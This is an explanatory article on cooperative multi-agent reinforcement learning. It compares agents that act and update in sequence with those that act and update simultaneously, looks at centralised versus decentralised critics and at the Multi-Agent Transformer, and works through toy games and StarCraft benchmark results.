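# Sequential and simultaneous decision schemes in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: what each gives up in coordination

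## Background: acting in sequence and updating in sequence are separate choices

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. The agents may be army units in the video game StarCraft II or body parts of a single simulated robot in the Multi-Agent MuJoCo benchmark. Because the reward depends on what every agent does, the agents have to find actions that work together.

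The agents in a team can choose their actions all at once, each from its own policy, or one after another, each taking account of the choices already made. Separately, training can update all the agents' policies at the same time or one at a time. Researchers call both acting in turn and updating in turn "sequential", which can be confusing because an algorithm can do one without the other.

### The cooperative Markov game

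The standard formal model is the fully cooperative Markov game. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines it by $n$ agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $r(s, a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each time step every agent $i$ takes an action $a_i$, and together these form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The team then receives a single reward and moves to a new state, both of which depend on the joint action. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

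A small example illustrates most of the definitions. Two robots are carrying a crate and must leave the room by the left or right door. The team earns 10 if both go left, which is the shorter route, and 6 if both go right. If they split, the crate jams and the team earns nothing. The game ends after one step.

In most real tasks no agent sees the whole state. The partially observed form of the game, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), therefore gives each agent its own observation $o_i$. For example, if the left door is sometimes locked and only robot 1's camera shows the lock, robot 2 has to choose without knowing whether the door is locked. Partial observability makes good joint behaviour much harder to compute. A finite, fully observed problem can be solved optimally in time polynomial in its size, while the Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which means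 roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case (Amato, 2026, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Agents also generally need to remember what they have seen. Many papers write policies over the current observation alone, which Amato warns can be arbitrarily worse than using the full history. In the formulas below, $o_i$ can stand for either the current observation or the full history.

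### Values, advantages and the clipped update

A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ when it observes $o_i$. The joint policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability distribution over the whole team's actions, given everything the team observes. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, and learning aims to maximise its expected value,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

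Three further quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is. The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the team follows $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return when the team first takes joint action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Their difference is the joint advantage,

$$A_\pi(s, a) = Q_\pi(s, a) - V_\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better a team action is than the team's average under its current policy. If each robot picks a door by a fair coin toss, with both doors open, the four outcomes are equally likely and the value is 4. Going left together then has an advantage of +6, going right together +2, and splitting up −4.

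Policy-gradient methods use such advantages to adjust a policy's parameters $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimator of the gradient, written here for a single agent:

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t\big].$$

A step along $\hat g$ makes actions with a positive estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In an actor-critic method, the policy is the actor, and a second learned function, the critic, estimates the values used to compute the advantage.

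The estimator holds only near the policy that collected the data, so several steps on one batch can push the policy too far. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method on which most algorithms in this field build, deals with this through the importance ratio $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. It maximises

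$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big],$$

typically with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Take an action that had probability 0.5 and an advantage of +6. Raising its probability to 0.6 brings the ratio to 1.2 and the term to 7.2. Raising it to 0.9 still yields only 7.2, so the objective offers no incentive to go further. The minimum makes the rule lopsided on purpose. If the advantage was −4 and the new policy has nonetheless moved to 0.9, the full penalty of −7.2 applies.

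The clip takes less computation than a trust region, the explicit limit on how far a policy may move in one update that it replaces. Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with the clip at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clip or penalty, though a very low score on one task pulled the second average below zero. In the multi-agent versions, the ratio usually covers one agent's action, so the clip limits each agent separately.

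### Two ways to factor a joint policy

With $n$ agents and $k$ actions each there are $k^n$ joint actions, too many to list for a large team. Practical methods build the joint policy out of one piece per agent. The usual construction multiplies the agents' separate probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i).$$

These agents act independently, without seeing each other's current actions, so the robots, each flipping its own coin, jam the crate half the time.

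The alternative is an auto-regressive joint policy, which follows the chain rule of probability:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid o)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid o, a_1)\cdots\pi_n(a_n \mid o, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}).$$

If robot 1 tosses its coin and robot 2 copies the result, the team leaves by each door half the time, never jams, and earns 8 on average instead of 4. Copying helps only while robot 1 is still choosing at random. Two independent robots that have both settled on the left door earn 10, and no chain can beat that. Amato notes that a Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, but policy-gradient learners have to pass through random policies to reach it.

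The execution order is the order in which agents choose their actions within a time step. The environment does not change until every agent has chosen and it receives the joint action. Acting in sequence is therefore different from the ordinary sequence of time steps, which is a third possible meaning of "sequential decision-making".

### What "sequential" can refer to

Whether agents see one another's current actions is a property of the finished policy, separate from how training updates the policies. In a simultaneous update, all agents change at once from the same data, without accounting for one another's changes. In a sequential update, they change one after another, and each accounts for the changes already made. In the example of the two coin-tossing robots, when robot 1 goes left half the time, going left is worth 5 to robot 2 on average and going right is worth 3. If training first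 raises robot 1's probability of going left to 0.6, a sequential update of robot 2 uses the new values, 6 and 2.4, while a simultaneous update still uses 5 and 3. After either kind of update, the robots still choose their doors at the same moment, and neither sees the other's choice.

Agents can update in turn without gathering new data each time. *Order Matters* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of method. The first collects new episodes after each agent's update, so it uses only one $n$th of its samples for each agent. The second updates the whole team in turn from one batch.

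Designers also choose what the agents observe, which is easily confused with who sees whose action. If the robots share their camera images, robot 2 learns that the left door is locked. But when both doors are open, robot 2 cannot tell from the images which one robot 1 is about to take. Sometimes an action also reveals what another agent observed. If robot 2 sees robot 1 turn right, it may infer that the left door is locked, even without access to the camera.

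What a policy observes also determines where it can run. Under centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), training may use any information, including the other agents' observations and policies, but each agent acts on local information alone. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to planning research and earlier work on team decisions, and remarks that nobody seems to have defined it formally. CTDE methods typically use a centralised critic, which estimates value from team-wide information during training and is not used at execution. Under centralised execution, the agents' choices may depend on information from the whole team when they act, which requires either a central controller or fast, reliable communication. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, used one central agent to control all the units and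 sample their actions in sequence.

Five algorithms descended from PPO recur in the comparison of the two schemes. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced Independent PPO (IPPO), in which policy and critic both use local observations. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) studied Multi-Agent PPO (MAPPO), which gives the critic team-wide input. Kuba and colleagues developed Heterogeneous-Agent PPO (HAPPO), and Wang and colleagues developed Agent-by-agent Policy Optimization (A2PO). *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) presented the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which produces the team's actions one at a time, much as a language model produces words. It also included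 a variant, MAT-Dec, with a separate policy for each agent.

| Algorithm | Acting within a time step | Updating | What each policy observes | What the critic takes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | Simultaneous | Simultaneous | Own observations | Own observations |
| MAPPO | Simultaneous | Simultaneous | Own observations | Team-wide information |
| HAPPO | Simultaneous | Sequential | Full state (in the theory) | Full state (in the theory) |
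| A2PO | Simultaneous | Sequential | Full state (in the theory) | Full state (in the theory) |
| MAT | Sequential | Simultaneous | All agents' observations, plus earlier agents' actions | All agents' observations |
| MAT-Dec | Simultaneous | Simultaneous | Own observations | All agents' observations |

HAPPO updates its agents' policies one at a time, but the agents act simultaneously and do not need to know one another's choices. MAT's agents act one at a time, but a single training step updates all of their policies in parallel. This is possible because the stored data already contain every earlier agent's action. No algorithm in the table combines sequential acting with sequential updating.

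The papers introducing HAPPO and MAT both use wording that blurs the two choices. Kuba and colleagues motivate HAPPO by imagining agents that pick actions one after another, each improving on what its predecessors have picked, although HAPPO's agents never act that way. Wen and colleagues, building on the same mathematics, list a "sequential update scheme" among MAT's key insights, but also explain that MAT's agents do not wait for one another's updates. The distinction affects what has been proved about each method. Kuba and colleagues proved that an idealised form of their sequential update has monotonic improvement, meaning that the expected return never falls from one update to the next. Wen and colleagues claim the same property for MAT, but Amato objects that it remains unproven for MAT because MAT does not update each agent against its predecessors' new policies.

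Researchers use the CTDE label just as loosely. They often apply it to MAT, but Amato points out that MAT needs centralised execution, since every action depends on the other agents' observations and on the actions already chosen. Wen and colleagues added MAT-Dec specifically to allow a fair comparison with CTDE methods. Conversely, IPPO was introduced as independent learning, but its agents share one set of network weights (parameter sharing), which Amato counts as centralised training.

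### Nash equilibrium in a game with one reward

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy that no single agent can improve by changing only its own policy. In a shared-reward game, as Kuba and colleagues write it, the joint policy $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium if

$$J(\pi^*) \ge J(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$, where $\pi^*_{-i}$ stands for the unchanged policies of all the others. The best joint policy always passes this test, because any agent that could improve on it alone would raise the whole team's return. Worse policies can pass it too. Suppose both robots always go right and earn 6. If either switches to the left door by itself, the crate jams and the return drops to 0, so neither has a reason to move, even though 10 is available. The definition considers one change at a time, and getting from the right door to the left takes two changes at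 once.

The crate game has an even worse equilibrium. If each robot independently goes left with probability 3/8, either door gives its partner an expected reward of exactly 3.75, so neither robot can gain by changing its odds. The team would earn slightly more if each robot tossed a fair coin. Agents that share a reward have no conflict of interest, but they can still get stuck at a poor equilibrium, so convergence to an equilibrium does not guarantee a good outcome. Kuba and colleagues proved that their idealised sequential procedure, with a randomly drawn update order, has only Nash equilibria as its limit points, and Amato cautions that the equilibrium it reaches "could be good or bad".

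## Independent actors trained with a centralised critic

The most common way to train agents that act simultaneously is to give each agent its own actor and train all the actors with a centralised critic. In the crate game, such a critic can learn that going left is worth 10 to a robot if its partner also goes left, and nothing if the partner goes right. This helps the robots less than researchers long assumed, because each still has to choose without knowing what the other will do.

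### The basic algorithm

Training repeats three steps:

1. The agents act, each sampling an action $a_i$ from its own policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is that agent's history of observations and actions. The training program records the joint history $h$, the joint action $a$, the team's reward $r$ and what happened next.
2. The program fits the critic $\hat Q(h, a)$ by shrinking the squared difference between its estimate and the target $r + \gamma \hat Q(h', a')$, where $h'$ and $a'$ are the joint history and joint action one step later.
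3. The program updates every actor, moving agent $i$'s parameters along

$$\hat g_i = \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, \hat Q(h, a).$$

The same critic estimate multiplies every actor's own gradient. When both robots go left, the value of 10 makes going left more likely for each. This simultaneous update does not guarantee that the team's return will stay the same or rise. After training, the program discards the critic and keeps only the actors.

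### What each critic takes in

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (MADDPG), which suits continuous actions such as a steering angle. Each actor is a deterministic function $a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$, with noise added during training for exploration. Each agent also has its own critic, which takes in the whole team's observations $x$ and actions. The actor's gradient passes through the critic:

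$$\hat g_i = \nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\,\nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_n)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}.$$

The second factor shows which small change in agent $i$'s action would raise the value while the partners' actions stay fixed. These actions come from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, so they may reflect policies the partners no longer use. Separate critics allow each agent to have a different reward, but in a team with one reward, all the critics would estimate the same quantity.

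Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients (COMA), from *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017), addresses credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared reward. COMA uses one critic for the team and subtracts a separate baseline for each agent. The baseline averages over the actions that agent $i$ might have taken, holding everyone else's actions $a_{-i}$ fixed:

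$$A_i(h, a) = Q(h, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(h, (a_i', a_{-i})\big).$$

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proposes a small numerical example called the Morning Game. Agent 1 chooses cereal or pickles, and agent 2 chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other two combinations earn nothing. If both agents choose each option with equal probability and the critic is exact, COMA's advantages for agent 1 are as follows.

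| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Joint value | Agent 1's baseline | Agent 1's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal | Milk | 3 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Pickles | Milk | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Cereal | Vodka | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pickles | Vodka | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

Averaged over agent 2's choices, cereal has an advantage of +0.5 and pickles −0.5. Without the baseline, their average values would be 1.5 and 0.5, which are also 1 apart. The baseline does not bias the gradient because, as Amato explains, it does not depend on agent 1's own action, but it does remove some noise. In this example, the update always moves agent 1 towards cereal when agent 2 picks milk and towards pickles when agent 2 picks vodka. For each drink, the size of the update is the same whichever food agent 1 picked, so the remaining noise comes entirely from agent 2.

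In StarCraft battles, COMA learned faster and performed better after training than the other multi-agent actor-critic methods that Foerster and colleagues tested. They cautioned that centralised critics become harder to train as the number of agents grows.

MAPPO's critic is simpler, because it estimates the value $V(s)$ of a situation and takes in no current actions. PPO's usual procedure, generalised advantage estimation, then combines the rewards that followed with the critic's values:

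$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $\lambda$, often 0.95, sets how much weight later steps receive. In the crate game with fair coins, for example, both robots receive −4 when they split. Unlike COMA, MAPPO makes no attempt to separate one robot's contribution from the other's. Each actor then uses the advantage in its own clipped PPO update.

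IPPO uses the same formulas but replaces $V(s)$ with a value computed from the agent's own observations. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that without clipping in the policy and critic updates, IPPO performed poorly on all six StarCraft maps tested. Lowering the learning rate instead did not make up the difference.

### The actor's gradient still averages over partners

Lyu and colleagues compared the basic algorithm with one in which each agent has a decentralised critic $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, which takes in only that agent's history and action. They proved that once both kinds of critic have converged to the correct values, each actor receives the same gradient on average from either. The decentralised critic converges to the average of the centralised one over everything that agent $i$ cannot observe:

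$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(h, a) \mid h_i, a_i\big].$$

With a centralised critic, the actor's update takes the same average one stage later:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(h,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big].$$

The two sides are equal because the gradient term depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action, so the partners' histories and actions can be averaged out first. Suppose each robot chooses its action by a fair coin flip. When robot 1 goes left, a centralised critic supplies 10 or 0 depending on what robot 2 did, which averages to 5, while a decentralised critic supplies 5 every time.

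The consequence is easiest to see in the Climb Game, a standard test of coordination with the following rewards.

| | Agent 1: first action | Agent 1: second action | Agent 1: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: first action | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: second action | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: third action | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing actions at random, agent 1's three actions are worth −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average, and agent 2's are worth −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore drift towards their third action. A centralised critic quickly learns that the two first actions together earn 11. But that value enters agent 1's update only when agent 2 chooses its first action, and the −30 they earn when agent 2 chooses its second action outweighs it. This is called relative overgeneralisation, where each agent prefers an action that does fairly well against its partner's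 average behaviour over one that is best when the partner chooses the matching action.

Lyu and colleagues ran each method 50 times on this game. With either kind of critic, the agents converged to their third actions, which earn 5, while a single controller choosing both actions always found the pair worth 11. The agents' outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, since agent 2 could raise the reward to 6 by switching to its second action. In Move Box, where two agents must push a heavy box together to a near destination worth 10 or a far one worth 100, agents trained with either critic also converged to the lower reward.

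The equality implies that a converged critic of this kind does not push the actors towards a joint policy that only a central controller could carry out, because the actor's gradient averages over information the agent cannot have.

### Centralised critics make the updates noisier

Although the two critics give the same gradient on average, they differ in how much individual updates vary around it. Lyu and colleagues proved that, with converged values, the variance under a centralised critic is at least as large for every parameter of the actor. Up to a constant factor, the difference between the two covariance matrices is

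$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Var}\big(Q(h,a) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_i\,\nabla\log\pi_i^{\top}\Big].$$

This matrix's diagonal entries cannot be negative. They are zero only when the partners' actions and histories do not affect the value, or when the actor's gradient is zero.

Part of the extra variance comes from the partners' random actions. When agents choose at random in the Morning Game, the centralised critic values cereal at 3 or 0 depending on the drink, while the decentralised critic always values it at 1.5. Across 200 trials, the variance per episode was zero with decentralised critics and positive with centralised ones.

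A centralised critic's estimates also vary with what the other agents have observed. In the Guess Game, each agent sees a random binary signal and tries to guess the other's. The team earns 10 if both guess correctly, −10 if both guess wrongly and 0 otherwise. A decentralised critic correctly values every guess at 0. A centralised critic receives both signals, so its estimates are 10, −10 or 0, with a variance of 50, even though neither agent can use the difference. Lyu and colleagues also tested a version with a safe action that earns 5 if both agents take it. Agents with decentralised critics reliably learned to take it, while agents with centralised critics did so less reliably. Changing the reward and penalty to 100 and −100 made the problem worse, and larger batches of data eased it.

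The extra noise also hurt learning in some larger tasks. In Dec-Tiger, two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. The team receives a reward of −2 for listening, which gives each agent the tiger's location with 85% accuracy. It receives 20 if both agents open the treasure door and −100 if they open different doors. Agents with a centralised critic learned to open an agreed door immediately without listening, and those with decentralised critics did better. In Capture Target, where two agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, agents with a centralised critic did worse than those with decentralised critics as the grid grew to 12 by 12 cells.

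On most of the tasks, however, including three easy StarCraft maps, the two kinds of critic performed about equally well. The theorem assumes critics that have already converged, but real critics have to be learned while the policies are changing, and this is easier with a centralised critic. It needs only a few samples to learn that cereal with milk earns 3, while a decentralised critic is trained on a reward of 3 for cereal on one occasion and 0 on the next, and the correct average shifts whenever agent 2's policy does. The choice of critic therefore determines where the averaging over partners takes place. A decentralised critic does it while learning values, which makes the values less accurate, and a centralised critic leaves it to the actor's updates, which makes them noisier. Lyu and colleagues expected neither to be better in every case, but considered decentralised critics the better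 starting point for large teams.

### Critics that take in the state

Many implementations give the critic the environment's true state instead of the agents' histories. The state can come from a simulator during training and is usually much more compact than a history. But Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a critic based on the state alone can bias the actors' gradients, making them wrong even on average. The state leaves out what the agents have observed so far, which affects their future behaviour.

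A fixed policy for Dec-Tiger shows how a state-based critic can misestimate values. Both agents listen twice, then each opens the door that its own hints favour, guessing if the hints conflict. At the start, listening has a value of −16.175, which is negative because the agents often open different doors. A state-based critic estimates this value as −18.175. It cannot distinguish the first listen from the second because the state includes the tiger's position but not how many times the agents have listened.

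The error can be much larger. Suppose both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice. If they listened once more, this policy would have them then open the right-hand door, for an average reward of 19.93 minus the penalty for the extra listen. The state-based critic would still value that listen at −18.175. Lyu and colleagues advise against state-based critics in tasks where agents have to gather information.

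As an alternative, Lyu and colleagues propose a critic that takes in both the state and the joint history, which they prove is unbiased. In theory, with exact values, its updates have the highest variance, followed by those of a critic based on the joint history alone and then those of a decentralised critic. In practice, it performed about as well as the others on most tasks, and usually better on complicated tasks and those where much of the state is hidden from the agents, because its values were easier to learn. Lyu and colleagues recommend it as the default for an unfamiliar task.

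The bias tends not to show up in the popular benchmarks. When Lyu and colleagues trained COMA with different critics, the state-based critic did best in most StarCraft scenarios. A StarCraft unit observes everything within a certain radius, and more distant units rarely affect what it should do, so remembering the past adds little. The bias can also help by accident. In Move Box, agents trained with the state-based critic reached the far destination, which was worth 100. Agents trained with history-based critics missed it.

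### The practical case for centralised critics

Yu and colleagues give the usual argument for MAPPO's design, which is that global information makes values easier to learn and accurate values reduce the variance of the policy updates. Suppose the left door is locked in half the episodes and only robot 1's camera shows it. A critic that receives the camera image can subtract a lower value from the return when the door is locked, so robot 2's update does not penalise its action for the lock.

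This does not contradict the variance theorem, because that theorem compares critics that estimate the value of particular actions. MAPPO and IPPO both compute advantages from the observed team reward, so the partners' random choices add noise to the advantages in both methods. With both doors open and fair coins, a robot that goes left receives +6 or −4 under either method.

To test how well PPO works for teams, Yu and colleagues ran MAPPO and IPPO on four benchmarks: simple particle-world tasks, 23 StarCraft maps, six Google Research Football scenarios and the card game Hanabi. They mainly compared them with QMIX, which combines the agents' separate action values into a team value and learns from stored experience. They tuned each method over the same number of training settings. The table shows median win rates (%) over six runs on four of the harder StarCraft maps.

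| StarCraft map | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 84.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| 27 Marines against 30 Marines | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 |

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, MAPPO and IPPO matched or beat QMIX on most maps with the same number of samples. The two performed similarly on nearly every map, with the 27-Marine map the main exception. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had earlier reported that IPPO won 80% of games on Corridor while MAPPO won none, and that IPPO won 60% on the Hydralisk map while MAPPO won about 9%. Those MAPPO figures came from another group's implementation, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also found that giving their own critics the full state made results worse on hard maps. Since Yu and colleagues' MAPPO wins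 nearly all its games on Corridor, the earlier gap probably reflected how the critic was built and trained more than any flaw in centralised critics.

Performance depended heavily on the critic's input. Concatenating all the agents' observations worked badly, particularly on maps with many agents, because the input became so large. StarCraft's own global state worked better but omits details such as which actions an agent currently has available. Combining the global state with the agent's own observation worked best, and removing the duplicated features helped further on several maps. This combined input is close to what Lyu and colleagues recommend, and they count MAPPO among the methods whose critics use both history and state.

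Yu and colleagues also had to train more cautiously than is usual with a single agent. They advise making at most 10 passes over each batch on hard tasks, keeping the clipping range below 0.2, and not splitting the batch. Using the whole batch at once gave the best performance on 22 of the 23 StarCraft maps. They suggest that caution helps because smaller policy changes keep the behaviour of each agent's partners more stable.

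In the football scenario with three attackers against one defender, MAPPO scored in 88% of attempts and QMIX in 8%. This result is evidence for PPO rather than for centralised critics, because every football agent already observes the full state, which makes MAPPO and IPPO the same algorithm there.

Hanabi is more informative, because players see everyone's cards except their own, and MAPPO's critic can receive the hidden cards as input. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points out of 25 and MAPPO 23.89. With five, IPPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO 23.04. Because Hanabi's players take turns, MAPPO's lead in the five-player game cannot come from better coordination of simultaneous choices.

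## Auto-regressive joint policies: later agents condition on earlier agents' actions

An independent actor must average over all the actions its partners might take at the same time step. In an auto-regressive joint policy, each agent conditions on the actions earlier agents have chosen, so it averages only over the actions of later agents. The first agent in the execution order knows no more about its partners' actions than an independent actor does, while the last agent knows all of them.

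### One large choice becomes several small ones

With eight agents and five actions each, a policy that picks the joint action in one step needs a probability for each of the $5^8 = 390{,}625$ combinations. The chain factorisation needs five probabilities from each agent, or 40 in total.

The chain rule reduces the number of outputs but not the amount to learn. The eighth agent's five probabilities can differ for each of the 78,125 combinations of earlier actions. A table covering every case for all eight agents would contain 390,624 free numbers, as many as a table of joint probabilities. Practical methods avoid this by using a neural network that takes the earlier actions as input and treats similar combinations alike.

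Wen and colleagues argue that choosing in sequence also makes it cheaper to search for a good joint action, because the agents' options add up instead of multiplying. Their argument rests on an identity that splits the joint advantage into one term per agent:

$$A_\pi(o, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(o, a_{1:i-1}, a_i).$$

Each term measures how much agent $i$'s action raises the expected return, given the earlier agents' actions $a_{1:i-1}$ and assuming later agents follow their current policies. If every agent finds an action with a positive term, the joint action has a positive advantage.

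A positive advantage only means that a joint action beats the team's current average. In the Climb Game, two agents choosing at random average −3.4. Suppose agent 1 chooses first and values each action by its average reward when agent 2 replies at random. Its third action looks best at 3.7, while its first averages −6.3. Agent 1 therefore picks its third action, and agent 2 sees this and replies with its second, for a reward of 6. This is better than the average, but both agents choosing their first action would give 11. If agent 2 already gave the best reply to each action, agent 1's three actions would be worth 11, 7 and 6, and it would choose the first. Choosing in sequence therefore finds the best joint action only if the early agents' values reflect good replies from the later ones.

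Having each agent in turn take its most probable action can also miss a trained policy's most probable joint action. Suppose agent 1 goes left with probability 0.6 and agent 2 then chooses evenly between two actions, so each of those joint actions has probability 0.3. If agent 1 goes right, agent 2 always chooses the same action, so that joint action has probability 0.4. This is the most probable joint action, but the agents never choose it because agent 1's most probable action is to go left.

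### Inside the Multi-Agent Transformer

MAT is based on the transformer, a neural network originally designed for machine translation. In translation, an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder produces the translation word by word. MAT's encoder processes the agents' observations, and its decoder produces their actions one agent at a time within a single time step.

Both halves use attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw information from others. Each position produces three vectors, a query, a key and a value (unrelated to the value of a state). Stacking these into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives

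$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Each position receives a weighted average of the value vectors, with the most weight on those whose keys best match its query.

**The encoder.** Attention in the encoder is unrestricted, so the encoding $\hat o^i$ of agent $i$'s observation can include information from every other agent. The encoder also serves as the critic. It produces one value estimate per agent and learns by minimising

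$$L_{\text{enc}}(\phi) = \frac{1}{Tn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[r_t + \gamma V_{\bar\phi}(\hat o^i_{t+1}) - V_\phi(\hat o^i_t)\Big]^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps and $\bar\phi$ is an older copy of the encoder's parameters that changes only every few passes over the data. All $n$ estimates predict the same team return, and MAT averages them before computing the advantage.

**The decoder.** The decoder's input is a list of the actions chosen so far. Since the first agent has no predecessors, the list begins with an arbitrary start symbol. For three agents, the decoder works as follows:

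| Agent choosing | Actions the decoder can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | Start symbol only |
| 2 | Start symbol, agent 1's action |
| 3 | Start symbol, agent 1's action, agent 2's action |

A mask enforces this pattern by setting the attention weights on later positions to zero. A second attention step combines the actions with the encoded observations, and a final layer outputs the current agent's action probabilities. The second step is also masked, but information from every agent's observation is still available because the encoder has already mixed the observations.

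**The clipped objective.** The decoder trains on PPO's clipped objective, summed over agents, with an importance ratio that includes the earlier actions:

$$\rho^i_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a^i_t \mid \hat o^{1:n}_t, a^{1:i-1}_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^i_t \mid \hat o^{1:n}_t, a^{1:i-1}_t)}.$$

Every agent's ratio multiplies the same joint advantage. Wen and colleagues base their claim of monotonic improvement on later agents conditioning on earlier agents' actions, but the claim remains unproven.

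Suppose both robots in the crate game begin by choosing at random. Robot 2 receives +6 for going left when robot 1 also goes left, and −4 for going left when robot 1 goes right. If robot 2 acts independently, both rewards adjust the same probability of going left, and their average effect is only +1 in favour of left. In MAT, robot 2 has a separate probability of going left for each of robot 1's actions. The +6 raises the probability after robot 1 goes left, and the −4 lowers it after robot 1 goes right, so robot 2 learns to copy robot 1. The separation is imperfect because both probabilities come from one network, and a change to one can disturb the other.

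### Why training is parallel and acting is not

Training requires only one pass through the decoder per time step, because the stored data already include every agent's action. The decoder receives the start symbol followed by the actions of agents 1 to $n-1$, and returns all $n$ probability distributions at once. Without the mask, it could access the action whose probability it is supposed to predict. Language models train on stored text in the same way.

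When the team acts, the decoder has to generate actions one at a time because there are no stored actions to feed in. The encoder runs once, and the decoder produces agent 1's action probabilities. The program samples an action, adds it to the decoder's input and runs the decoder again for agent 2. Eight agents need eight decoding steps, so the delay grows with the size of the team.

The order of the agents is arbitrary in MAT, but later variants learn it. *AOAD-MAT* (2025), for example, also predicts which agent should act next. Amato points out that MAT has no recurrent layers and uses only the current observations, so it cannot draw on anything the agents saw earlier in the episode.

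### Sharing actions without sharing observations

Agents can share their actions without sharing what they observe. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the factorisation

$$\pi(a \mid o) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i, a_{1:i-1}),$$

in which each agent knows its own observation and the earlier agents' actions. The agents only have to broadcast their actions, which are usually much smaller than observations. MAT needs every observation in one place before anyone can act.

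The reward lost by leaving out the observations depends on which robot observes what. Suppose the left door is locked in half the episodes, only robot 1's camera shows the lock, and trying a locked door earns nothing. If robot 1 chooses first, it can go left when the door is open and right when it is locked. Robot 2 copies it, and the team averages 8. If robot 2 chooses first, it has to choose without information about the lock. Its best option is always to go right, which earns 6, the same as two independent robots can achieve. MAT's robots can earn 8 in either order, because both have information about the lock before they choose.

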